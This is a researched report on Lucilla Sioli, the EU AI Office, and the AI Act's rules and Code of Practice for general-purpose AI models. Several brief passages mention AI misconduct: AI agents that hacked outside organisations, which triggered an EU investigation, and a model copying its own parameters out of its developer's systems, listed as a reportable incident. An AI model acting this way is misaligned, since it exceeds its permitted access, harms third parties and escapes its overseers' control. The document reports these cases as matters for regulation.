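# Lucilla Sioli and the EU AI Office's rules for general-purpose AI

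## Who is Lucilla Sioli, and what does the EU AI Office do?

Lucilla Sioli is an economist and European Commission official who heads the EU AI Office. The Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The Office also runs EU policy on AI research and encourages more European businesses and public bodies to use AI.

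Companies that build large models have reason to follow what Sioli says, because the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, states their duties in fairly general terms and her staff check whether they meet them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later the Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

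### Career

Sioli holds two doctorates in economics, from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan, and has worked for the Commission since 1997. The Innovative Health Initiative (IHI), an EU partnership for health research, gives these details in *Lucilla Sioli*, the biography it publishes because she sits on its governing board.

Sioli earlier ran the Commission's "Digital Economy and Skills" unit, which managed policy on digital skills and published the Digital Economy and Society Index, a regular comparison of how far each member state had digitised. By 2019 she had become director for AI and digital industry, according to *Lucilla Sioli*, a speaker biography published by the SXSW festival. Her directorate funded research in microelectronics, photonics and robotics, and developed the Commission's policy on AI.

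On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced that Sioli would lead the new AI Office from 16 June. The decision came sooner than expected. Kroet noted in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* that Sioli had said formal approval of the reorganisation would take longer.

The latest firmly dated evidence that Sioli directs the EU AI Office is her interview of 28 August 2025 with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, transcribed in *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025). A copy of the Wikipedia entry *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* also lists her as director "as of 2026", though this is weaker evidence.

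### Her part in EU AI policy before the Office

The EU took about six years to get from ethical advice to a binding law. In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 outside experts, who published voluntary ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in April 2019, with requirements such as human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission argued for legal obligations on high-risk uses, which it called an "ecosystem of trust", and set out plans for investment, which it called an "ecosystem of excellence". The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

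That proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. The member states added general-purpose AI to their negotiating position in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, and the European Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models in June 2023. Negotiators for the Parliament, the member states and the Commission agreed on the final version in December 2023. The part of the law that now gives Sioli's Office most of its power over companies was therefore added late, largely because of pressure from outside the Commission.

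It is hard to establish how much of this was her own work. She was the responsible director for most of the period. Conference organisers listed her in that role in 2020 (in the speaker profile *Dr. Lucilla Sioli*) and in 2023 (in OECD's *Lucilla Sioli*), when she was also in charge of semiconductor policy. ISES Global's *Lucilla Sioli*, an undated biography from a semiconductor industry body, gives the most specific description. It lists her as responsible for policy development "including regulatory approaches such as the AI Act and the Chips Act". The Chips Act is the EU's law to support chip production.

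All of these describe a director's duties. They support the claim that her directorate developed the Commission's AI policy, but not that she was personally responsible for a chapter of the Act or a position in the negotiations. Much of the detailed work fell to Kilian Gross, one level below her, who was in charge of developing and coordinating AI policy in the department, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024).

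Her own account, given in the CSIS interview four years after the proposal, is short. She said that "when we made a proposal" for the Act, the Commission had very much in mind that it was regulating the use of a technology, and took care that the rules would not hinder innovation. She mentioned that her interviewer, Laura Caroli, had "also" been involved in the talks between the EU institutions, which suggests that Sioli took part in them too. Sioli's description fits the 2021 proposal, which regulated uses, better than the final Act, which regulates uses but also puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models whatever their customers do with them.

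### The AI Act in outline

The Act regulates most AI according to what a system is for. A few uses are illegal, including "social scoring", in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them worse in an unrelated matter. Lawmakers have since extended the ban, from 2 December 2026, to AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual content without the consent of the person shown, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

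High-risk AI systems, which can harm people's safety or fundamental rights, are legal under certain conditions. They include some systems used in hiring and medical devices. Sioli told CSIS that before a company puts such a system on the market, it has to show that it has taken certain steps on data governance, human oversight and robustness. In most cases the company makes this assessment itself. To help, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write technical documents called harmonised standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply.

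The transparency rules apply to a broader group of products and require less. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, deepfakes need a visible label, and AI-generated content needs a mark that software can detect. Most AI systems fall outside all these groups and face almost no new duties.

General-purpose models do not fit a scheme of this kind, because the same model can draft a poem or sort job applications, and its maker may never learn which use a customer intends. The Act therefore has separate rules for them. Every provider, meaning the company or body that places a model on the EU market under its own name, has some basic duties, and providers of models with systemic risk have more. Marcelin gives examples of systemic risk, such as harm to democratic processes or to public and economic security. A model is in this class if it reaches a defined level of capability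 or if the Commission designates it. Its provider must then evaluate the model and assess the risks.

The Act's bans began to apply in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed that August. A 2026 amending law known as the AI omnibus pushed the high-risk rules back to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

Enforcement follows the same division. If a start-up uses an OpenAI model to build a program that ranks job applicants, the start-up is a downstream provider (a company that builds an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model) and its program is a high-risk system. A national market surveillance authority can demand the start-up's documents, evaluate the program and impose a fine. Only the Commission supervises OpenAI's model, so a model provider has a single supervisor for all 27 EU countries. Marcelin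 contrasts this with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which in principle leaves enforcement to national authorities and obliges them to cooperate on cross-border cases.

Member states have been slow to set up the national half of the system. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points had eight entries.

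### The Office and its units

The AI Office began as a reorganisation. The Commission took an existing part of its digital department, Directorate A, and restructured it, as Table.Media reported in *AI Office* (2024). Sioli had been director for AI before the change and was director for AI after it, with a new mandate under the Act and a plan to grow to 140 people. The new Office had five units and two advisers. Agence Europe named the first heads of unit in June 2024, and Bonini (2024), in *The Office for Artificial Intelligence of the European Union is born*, described what each unit was for:

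| Unit | Work | Head in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Uniform application of the Act across the EU, together with the member states; help with investigations and penalties | Kilian Gross |
| AI Safety | Systemic risks of very capable models, ways to reduce them, methods of testing | Vacant |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Research and development | Cécile Huet |
| AI for Societal Good | Uses of public benefit, such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Martin Bailey |
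| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Carrying out the EU's AI strategy | Małgorzata Nikowska |

The post of head of AI safety, shown as empty in the table, was vacant for a year and a half. Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades in digital policy, took the job only in December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. By then the rules for general-purpose models had applied for four months. In 2026 the safety unit had more than 40 of the Office's roughly 140 staff, according to figures Agence Europe quoted in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

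The post of lead scientific adviser stayed open even longer. It went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random. He was appointed as the EU was beginning to enforce key provisions of the Act, and his task is to support the scientific assessment of general-purpose models, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The other adviser, for international affairs, is Juha Heikkilä, and Paul-John Loewenthal now heads the regulation unit, according to the speaker list for Forum Global's *The International AI Summit 26*, a Brussels conference of 2 December 2026.

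The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists a sixth unit, for AI in health and life science, in addition to the original five. Sioli was already counting six units in August 2025. She told CSIS that "at least three, four" of them work on developing policy and on funding research and innovation, so by her count at least half the units mainly promote AI.

Sioli calls innovation policy and trust policy "two sides of the same coin" and sees no conflict between them. She argues that businesses and citizens will use AI only if they trust it, and that rules help create that trust. Her argument depends on regulation raising people's trust enough to make up for what it costs companies, but she offered no measurement of either in the interview.

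As a regulator, the Office develops benchmarks and methods for testing models, decides which models carry systemic risk, prepares guidelines and investigates possible infringements. It also helps companies find places to test new systems under supervision, and supports programmes such as GenAI4EU, which looks for uses of generative AI in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector. In November 2026, while the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic was still recent news, the European Commission expected nearly 1,000 people at a Brussels summit on speeding up the use of AI in European industry, according to its *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake*.

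Both tasks affect a European developer such as Mistral, because the EU's innovation policy exists to help firms like it and the Office has to supervise its general-purpose model. The two tasks may look quite separate to an American company.

### Who decides

Sioli is a director in a much larger department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), which has the same mixture of tasks as her Office. In the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, the department undertakes to "support, fund and regulate" digital technology. It also enforces EU rules on online platforms, digital markets and AI. Roberto Viola is its Director-General, and so Sioli's superior, according to the entry *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (CNECT)* in the EU's official staff directory, from the Publications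 Office of the EU.

The Office's political head is Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, who has held the digital portfolio since December 2024. She answers to the European Parliament for the Office and gave MEPs the staff figures for 2026. Thierry Breton was the responsible commissioner when the Office opened, and he said it would give the Commission "the necessary expertise to lead the implementation of the AI Act".

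The AI Office has no legal existence of its own. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission that helps put the law into practice and monitors AI systems and models. Writers on the Act, including Marcelin, attribute the enforcement power sometimes to the Office and sometimes to the Commission, and both descriptions fit this definition. Sioli's staff can collect the documents, test the model and prepare the case, but the Commission makes any formal decision against a company, including any fine. Sioli's statements in interviews are good evidence of how the supervising officials read the law, but they don't bind the Commission, and a company could not rely on them in court as it could on a formal decision.

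Three other bodies give advice. The AI Board has one representative from each member state, and it coordinates the national authorities and shares expertise. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts selected by the Commission, advises the Office on general-purpose models and helps national authorities when they ask. The Advisory Forum draws on a wider group of companies, start-ups, academics and civil society groups to give the Board and the Commission technical advice.

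## What must makers of general-purpose models do, and what is the Code of Practice for?

Since 2 August 2025, a company that places a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models also have to identify and reduce large-scale risks. Makers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

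In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models and companies the duties cover, a template for the summary of training data, and the Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary set of measures that a company can follow to show that it complies with the duties.

### Duties of every provider

A provider must write technical documentation for its model and keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, the file covers the model's architecture, training process and data, and the computing power and energy used. The AI Office can ask for the file, and national authorities can ask the Office to request it for them, but the public has no right to request it. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) records that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed an inquiry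 into energy use by general-purpose models in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data.

The model's maker must give a second set of documents to downstream providers without waiting for a request. It has to explain what the model is meant to do, how to integrate it, what kind of data it was trained on, and where that data came from. A start-up that builds a program to rank job applicants needs this information to meet its own duties for a high-risk system.

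The copyright policy concerns the material a provider collects for training. EU law lets rights holders opt their works out of this automated copying, and the provider must use up-to-date technology to detect and respect these opt-outs. The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The Commission released the template for the summary on 24 July 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025), nine days before the duty began.

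A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Some open-source developers are exempt from this duty and from both kinds of documentation, on the reasoning that anyone can inspect a model whose parameters are public. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because people can learn little about that data from the parameters. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence does not count as open source if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users.

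| Duty | Most models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
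| Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

These duties can begin before the model exists. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold for systemic risk or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts.

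A provider may argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is not among the most advanced and so belongs outside the class. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept good safeguards as a reason to place a model outside the class. It considers the risks still present, and the safeguards part of how the provider meets its duty to reduce them.

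The provider then has to evaluate the model with standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave badly. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a question-and-answer document from the drafting period, gives examples of these risks, including easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. The provider also has to protect the model and the hardware it runs on, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the guidelines, these include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems.

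These obligations apply for the model's whole lifecycle, which the Commission defines as starting with the main training run. Later versions that the same provider develops from that run count as the same model.

### Which models are covered

The Commission sorts models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. One of its three thresholds is in the Act. The other two come from the guidelines, which do not bind companies or courts, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

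- **10^23 operations** indicate a general-purpose model, if the model can also generate language, or images or video from text. This is about what developers use to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data.
- **10^25 operations**, the figure in the Act, create a presumption of systemic risk. In early 2025 the Commission put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.
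- **One third of the original model's compute** is the point at which a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself.

The lowest threshold has exceptions. A model that can only play chess or only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, even if it took 10^24 operations to train. A model below the threshold can be one if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

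For some large language models, the guidelines allow a simple estimate: 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. It suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is well above the threshold for a general-purpose model but below the one for systemic risk. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data would reach 3.6 × 10^25, and its provider would have to notify the Commission. With 15 trillion tokens of training data, a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

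A company that continues to train the 70-billion-parameter model would become a provider after 2.1 × 10^24 further operations, or about 5 trillion tokens. Few businesses that adapt a model to their own documents will come near this. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". A company that does cross the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

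The formula can underestimate the compute that counts toward the systemic-risk threshold, because providers must also include later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples they discarded. The smaller model in the example would cross the threshold if its maker used another 3.7 × 10^24 operations this way. But providers may leave out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs helped train the new one, so a small model can gain considerable ability without coming near the threshold. The Commission admits that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

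### How the Code was written

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake, wrote the Code, and the AI Office organised the process. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three MEPs had questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise.

The European Commission began work on the Code of Practice with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants on 30 September 2024. They joined four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The chairs published drafts, collected comments and revised the text. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs from October 2024. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) says providers had separate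 workshops because the Code was mainly addressed to them.

The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025 to give companies three months to prepare, but the chairs missed the deadline. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a European Parliament research note (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), reports that their first three drafts had failed to satisfy the participants. The fourth and final version came out on 10 July, 23 days before companies' duties began on 2 August. The Commission and the AI Board declared it adequate on 1 August.

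### What it contains and who signed

The Code has twelve commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), and Marcelin and Apraxine counted 40 measures under them. The commitments fall into three chapters.

The transparency chapter is the simplest and provides a form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, signatories promise not to get around paywalls when they collect data and to exclude websites known for piracy. Their web crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers may read, and other suitable machine-readable signals.

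The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory must describe the systemic risks of its model, decide what level of risk it will accept, estimate when future models might reach higher levels, and plan its safeguards accordingly. It must also say who in the company is responsible for overseeing and managing those risks, and give those people enough staff, money and computing power.

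Signing the Code has practical advantages. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and may count this in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign have to show in some other way that they comply, and the Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with those in the Code. But following the Code gives less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would, because it creates no presumption of compliance.

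OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign it.

The list of full signatories has since shrunk from 28 in an earlier European Commission version to 21 in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It lost eight little-known firms, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, but no large developers, and gained one new firm. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, are on neither list.

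### Sioli's account of the Code

Sioli explained the Code most fully in her August 2025 interview with CSIS. She called it "a very practical way" to make sure that models comply, and stressed that independent experts, not the Commission, had written it. For her staff, she said, "it's like a checklist, basically". She said that a company that signs shows it is willing to respect the rules, which creates "a certain trust that goes in both directions".

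When asked about companies that refuse to sign the Code, Sioli said that the Office "will have to ask more questions" because it will have more information to process, and that there was nothing "particularly unfriendly" about this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing the Code similarly says that these companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

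She got some details wrong. She said the Commission had appointed 17 experts, but its documents from the drafting period and its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) both give 13. She said the Code was published at the end of July, but it came out on 10 July. Her figure of "more than 25" signatories was right, since Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 on the first list.

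The comparison with a checklist fits the transparency chapter, where a company fills in a form, better than the safety chapter, where an official has to judge whether a company has chosen a sensible level of acceptable risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission's digital department in October 2026, explains how to interpret just one of the Code's commitments, on responsibility for risk within a company. It provides a detailed checklist for a single measure, which its summary describes as the most in need of clarification.

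Sioli has also presented the rules to researchers at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The abstract of her first talk, *View of AI from the European Commission* (Sioli, 2024), has one sentence on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models and several on supercomputers, start-ups and new uses of AI. A year later, nine days after the Code came out, she spoke at a workshop on technical AI governance. The abstract of that talk, *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, is mostly about supervision. It lists the Code, a tender for work on AI safety, a network of evaluators and the Scientific Panel, and the talk was also to cover how researchers can get involved. The Office had good reason to seek their help because, according to the guidelines published the day before her talk, outside evaluators are still few in practice and their methods may at first be inconsistent.

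### Criticism and replies

Technology companies complained that the Code went further than the law. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, an industry association, called the Code too prescriptive. He acknowledged that the safety measures were leaner than before, but thought the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse, and he wanted more time. Commissioner Virkkunen told doubters in general that the Code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". The Commission refused to move the Act's deadlines.

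The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Later that month, Sioli told CSIS that "there is no obligation to follow the Code of Practice". This is correct, as Meta's refusal to sign shows. But companies that don't sign can expect more work and closer attention, which puts some pressure on them to do so.

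Rights holders wanted strict technical rules on the use of their works. They objected in particular to robots.txt, which its designers never intended for copyright and which gives rights holders few options. The final text partly addresses this by requiring signatories to respect other suitable protocols too. It doesn't name a replacement, and Marcelin and Apraxine point out that rights holders had not agreed on one themselves.

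A group of MEPs including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Michael McNamara protested about the last weeks of drafting. They alleged that the Commission had allowed public transparency measures to be removed and the rules on risk to be weakened at a late stage. They also asked why Parliament had not been consulted on the changes when most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. The Commission had earlier argued for holding separate workshops with providers. Its argument explains why companies had a say in the text, but hardly why they should see the final version before legislators did. Benifei and McNamara nevertheless welcomed the finished Code as co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act. Benifei argued that providers had won important concessions and now had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

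Civil society groups thought the drafters had conceded too much to the companies. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, criticised emerging safety practice for treating ethical, legal and social questions only from a technical perspective. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that providers still partly decide for themselves what compliance and safety mean. For example, a company decides when it has tested a model enough, and nothing obliges it to disclose that this was a choice. She proposes a public classification of such decisions, which would let the Office compare companies without telling them what to decide. Her criticism applies most strongly to the safety chapter, which relies on each signatory's own criteria for acceptable risk.

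The Commission also promised signatories some leniency in the first year, but its documents differ on how much. According to the FAQ on the guidelines, the AI Office "will not" consider a signatory to have broken its commitments if it doesn't carry them all out immediately. According to the FAQ on signing, the Office "will not necessarily" do so. The first wording is close to a grace period, while the second leaves the Office free to object. Under either, a company could appear on the public list of signatories before it had kept all its promises. The Commission justified the leniency on the grounds that the Code had only just come out and that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time.

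The promise of leniency protected signatories less than it seemed to, because the Commission could not enforce the rules against anyone during that year, signatory or not. The duties still applied throughout, and the leniency ended when enforcement began.

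## How does she defend the EU's approach at home and abroad?

Sioli blames Europe's weak position in AI on the structure of the European market. Critics in the United States and in European industry often blame regulation, but she told CSIS that there is "no tradeoff between innovation and regulation".

She argues that the EU's 27 countries still have different employment laws and partly separate capital markets, which makes it hard for a company to grow across all of them. Europe has Spotify and Booking.com, but the biggest online platforms are American, and they already had the cloud computing and data that AI developers need. She also thinks Europe has weaker networks of technology companies than Silicon Valley or Seattle.

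The timing supports her, since American companies took the lead before the AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules on high-risk systems don't apply yet. Those rules could still slow European companies down once they take effect.

### Her case for the rules

Sioli defends the Act by saying that it regulates only risky uses, exempts research and development, and gives companies one law instead of a possible 27. The research exemption is narrower for the largest models, because their makers' duties start with the main training run.

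She developed the argument about a single law in Cornell Keynotes' *AI in the EU*, an undated podcast recorded after April 2025. A company that checks its high-risk system once can sell it anywhere in the EU, whereas a developer in the United States may have to study each state's laws. Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs, made the same comparison in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026). The advantage is real, but national authorities still enforce the high-risk rules, and many countries were late in naming those authorities.

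Lutz Finger, the Cornell professor who hosted the podcast, asked her who decides what counts as trustworthy. Sioli gave the example of a recruitment program that learns from past hiring and keeps suggesting white male engineers. Finger asked whether a fair program should choose equal numbers of men and women, reflect their shares of the profession, or pick whoever is most likely to succeed. Sioli answered that it should ignore gender and judge the abilities shown in people's CVs.

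Her next example shows why this is difficult. Some universities, she said, had selected students partly by their high school, which put applicants from poorer areas at a disadvantage. A program can do the same without any data on family income. Similarly, a recruitment program with no data on gender can still favour men if it gives higher scores for details that are more common in men's CVs.

The Act requires the developer to check for bias, document the system and warn users about its limits. Sioli said that "any serious data scientist" would do this anyway, so she doesn't consider the law particularly burdensome. Acceptable error rates are left to technical standards, which she said industry normally writes.

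She admitted that start-ups have mixed views and that some find the rules burdensome, but said most of those she talks to "totally get it" and use compliance with the Act as a selling point. This is plausible, since by her account European AI start-ups sell mostly to other businesses. But her impression is weak evidence, because start-ups that talk to the regulator may not be typical, and none had yet had to comply with the high-risk rules.

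### How much of AI does the Act regulate?

Sioli told CSIS that "90 percent of the artificial intelligence market is not regulated". On the podcast, she said the rules probably target "I don't know, 10% of the market".

Her figure is close to the Commission's own. In its impact assessment for the 2021 proposal, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, a range with a midpoint of 10%. Independent estimates were higher. In 2023 the German institute appliedAI classified 106 AI systems used in businesses and found 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear. Depending on the unclear cases, the high-risk share could be from 18% to 58%. In an earlier appliedAI survey of 113 European AI start-ups, a third expected their systems to be high-risk.

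None of these figures is conclusive. The institute's sample did not represent the whole market, and the institute assessed it against a draft of the Act. The final law exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, even in sensitive areas such as hiring, which should reduce the high-risk share. Sioli's 90% is best understood as an estimate of how much AI falls outside the high-risk rules, not how much is free of legal duties, because chatbots and image generators must follow transparency rules and the models underneath them have rules of their own.

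Critics can accept her number and still object, because the regulated part includes AI for healthcare, hiring and education, where a European company might most want to compete. A large share of the cost could therefore fall on a small part of the market. Even if most companies have no high-risk duties, those duties could still be excessive for the ones that do. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes a related complaint about how much the Act demands of high-risk systems, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real".

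A company whose product is among the 40% of unclear cases may have to pay for legal advice even if the product turns out to be exempt.

### The investment side

Sioli said on the podcast that legislation can support investment but "alone it cannot do much". The EU has had an investment policy for AI since 2018, when the Commission and the member states agreed the Coordinated Plan on AI. The plan, revised in 2021, aimed to raise public and private investment to €20 billion a year. The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April 2025 and covers computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in industry. IHI JU's *Lucilla SIOLI Bio* lists coordinating the Action Plan among her responsibilities.

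The plan relies on public supercomputers because Europe lacks cloud companies as large as America's. An "AI factory" is a supercomputing centre with added AI chips that also offers training and engineering help. Universities and start-ups use these centres for free, while larger companies pay. EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint body for supercomputing, counts 19 AI factories in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion.

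Sioli said in August 2025 that demand had already filled them. She also said that four of Europe's public supercomputers were among the ten most powerful in the world. By November 2026 only one of the EU's joint machines, JUPITER in Germany, was in the top ten, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

The plan also covers the use of AI. Sioli argues that Europe's economic strength lies in traditional industries such as cars and aerospace, so Europe benefits when those industries adopt AI, even if the model comes from elsewhere. She would prefer the model to be European. The Commission's Apply AI strategy, published in October 2025, is meant to remove obstacles to adoption in such industries and in healthcare.

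#### The gigafactories

Gigafactories are much larger computing centres for training the most advanced models, and private companies are to run most of them. In the first half of 2025 the Commission asked who might want to build one and got 76 expressions of interest. Sioli called the response overwhelming and told CSIS it showed that investors understood the AI Act and were willing to invest anyway.

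This is weak evidence about the Act. An expression of interest doesn't commit anyone to spend money. Many of the interested parties were energy and telecoms companies, and renting out computing power doesn't give a company the duties of a model provider. Such a company could invest in a gigafactory even if its customers found the rules a burden.

Sioli expected a formal call by the end of 2025 and a selection during 2026. The call opened on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) is more detailed, listing three large sites of that size and four medium ones with at least 75,000 chips each.

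The Commission hopes for about €30 billion, of which €20 billion would come from private investors, but much less is certain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU has committed €1 billion, which member states must at least match, and that another €4 billion depends on the next EU budget. The consortium must pay for construction. The EU and the member states promise to buy computing time once the site is running, and the EU's share can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment.

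The deadline has moved several times:

- **12 November 2026** was the original date. In October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).
- **4 February 2027** is the new deadline for the first of the call's two lots. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says that member states needed more time for their budget procedures.
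- **30 December 2026** is the new deadline for the second lot, to give bidders more time, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported.

The lack of bids in October is less worrying than it sounds, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders often wait until the end. Some bidders are clearly serious, such as a Spanish consortium that includes the country's government, Banco Santander and Telefónica. But nobody has won a contract, and the Commission now expects to choose the winners in early 2027. The sites are supposed to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

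Sioli wants the investment to make Europe more "sovereign", or less dependent on foreign technology. The gigafactories may only partly achieve this. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware. Open Future also points out that large American cloud companies may become the main early customers, and that services they sell from the sites may not have to meet the project's sovereignty conditions.

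### The timetable and the delay

Within days of the first bans taking effect in February 2025, the Commission published two sets of non-binding guidelines to explain the Act's terms. The first explains the prohibited practices. For example, a call centre may not use AI to track its employees' emotions, but the ban doesn't cover tracking its customers' emotions. The second explains what counts as an AI system, and excludes simple software such as a program that forecasts only by averaging past figures.

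Companies could also prepare early by joining the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme run by the AI Office. More than 100 companies signed its pledges in September 2024, promising among other things to identify which of their systems were likely to be high-risk. In Innovation News Network's *The AI Office*, the Office described the Pact as a way for businesses to share good practice and plan ahead.

Preparing for the high-risk rules was harder, because they depend on harmonised standards. The Act requires a suitable level of accuracy, for instance, but a developer needs a standard to know how to measure it and what to document. Without one, the developer must interpret the law on its own and risk an authority later disagreeing.

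The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. They work by consensus, and they had to turn broad aims such as protecting fundamental rights into requirements that a company can check. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause.

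Sioli was less definite on 28 August. She told CSIS that the standards bodies had until the end of the month to report their progress, and that the Commission was still assessing whether companies would be able to use the standards in time. She promised an answer "very, very soon" and noted that only Parliament and the member states could change a date in the law. She did not promise a delay or rule one out, and her answer proved more reliable than the spokesperson's.

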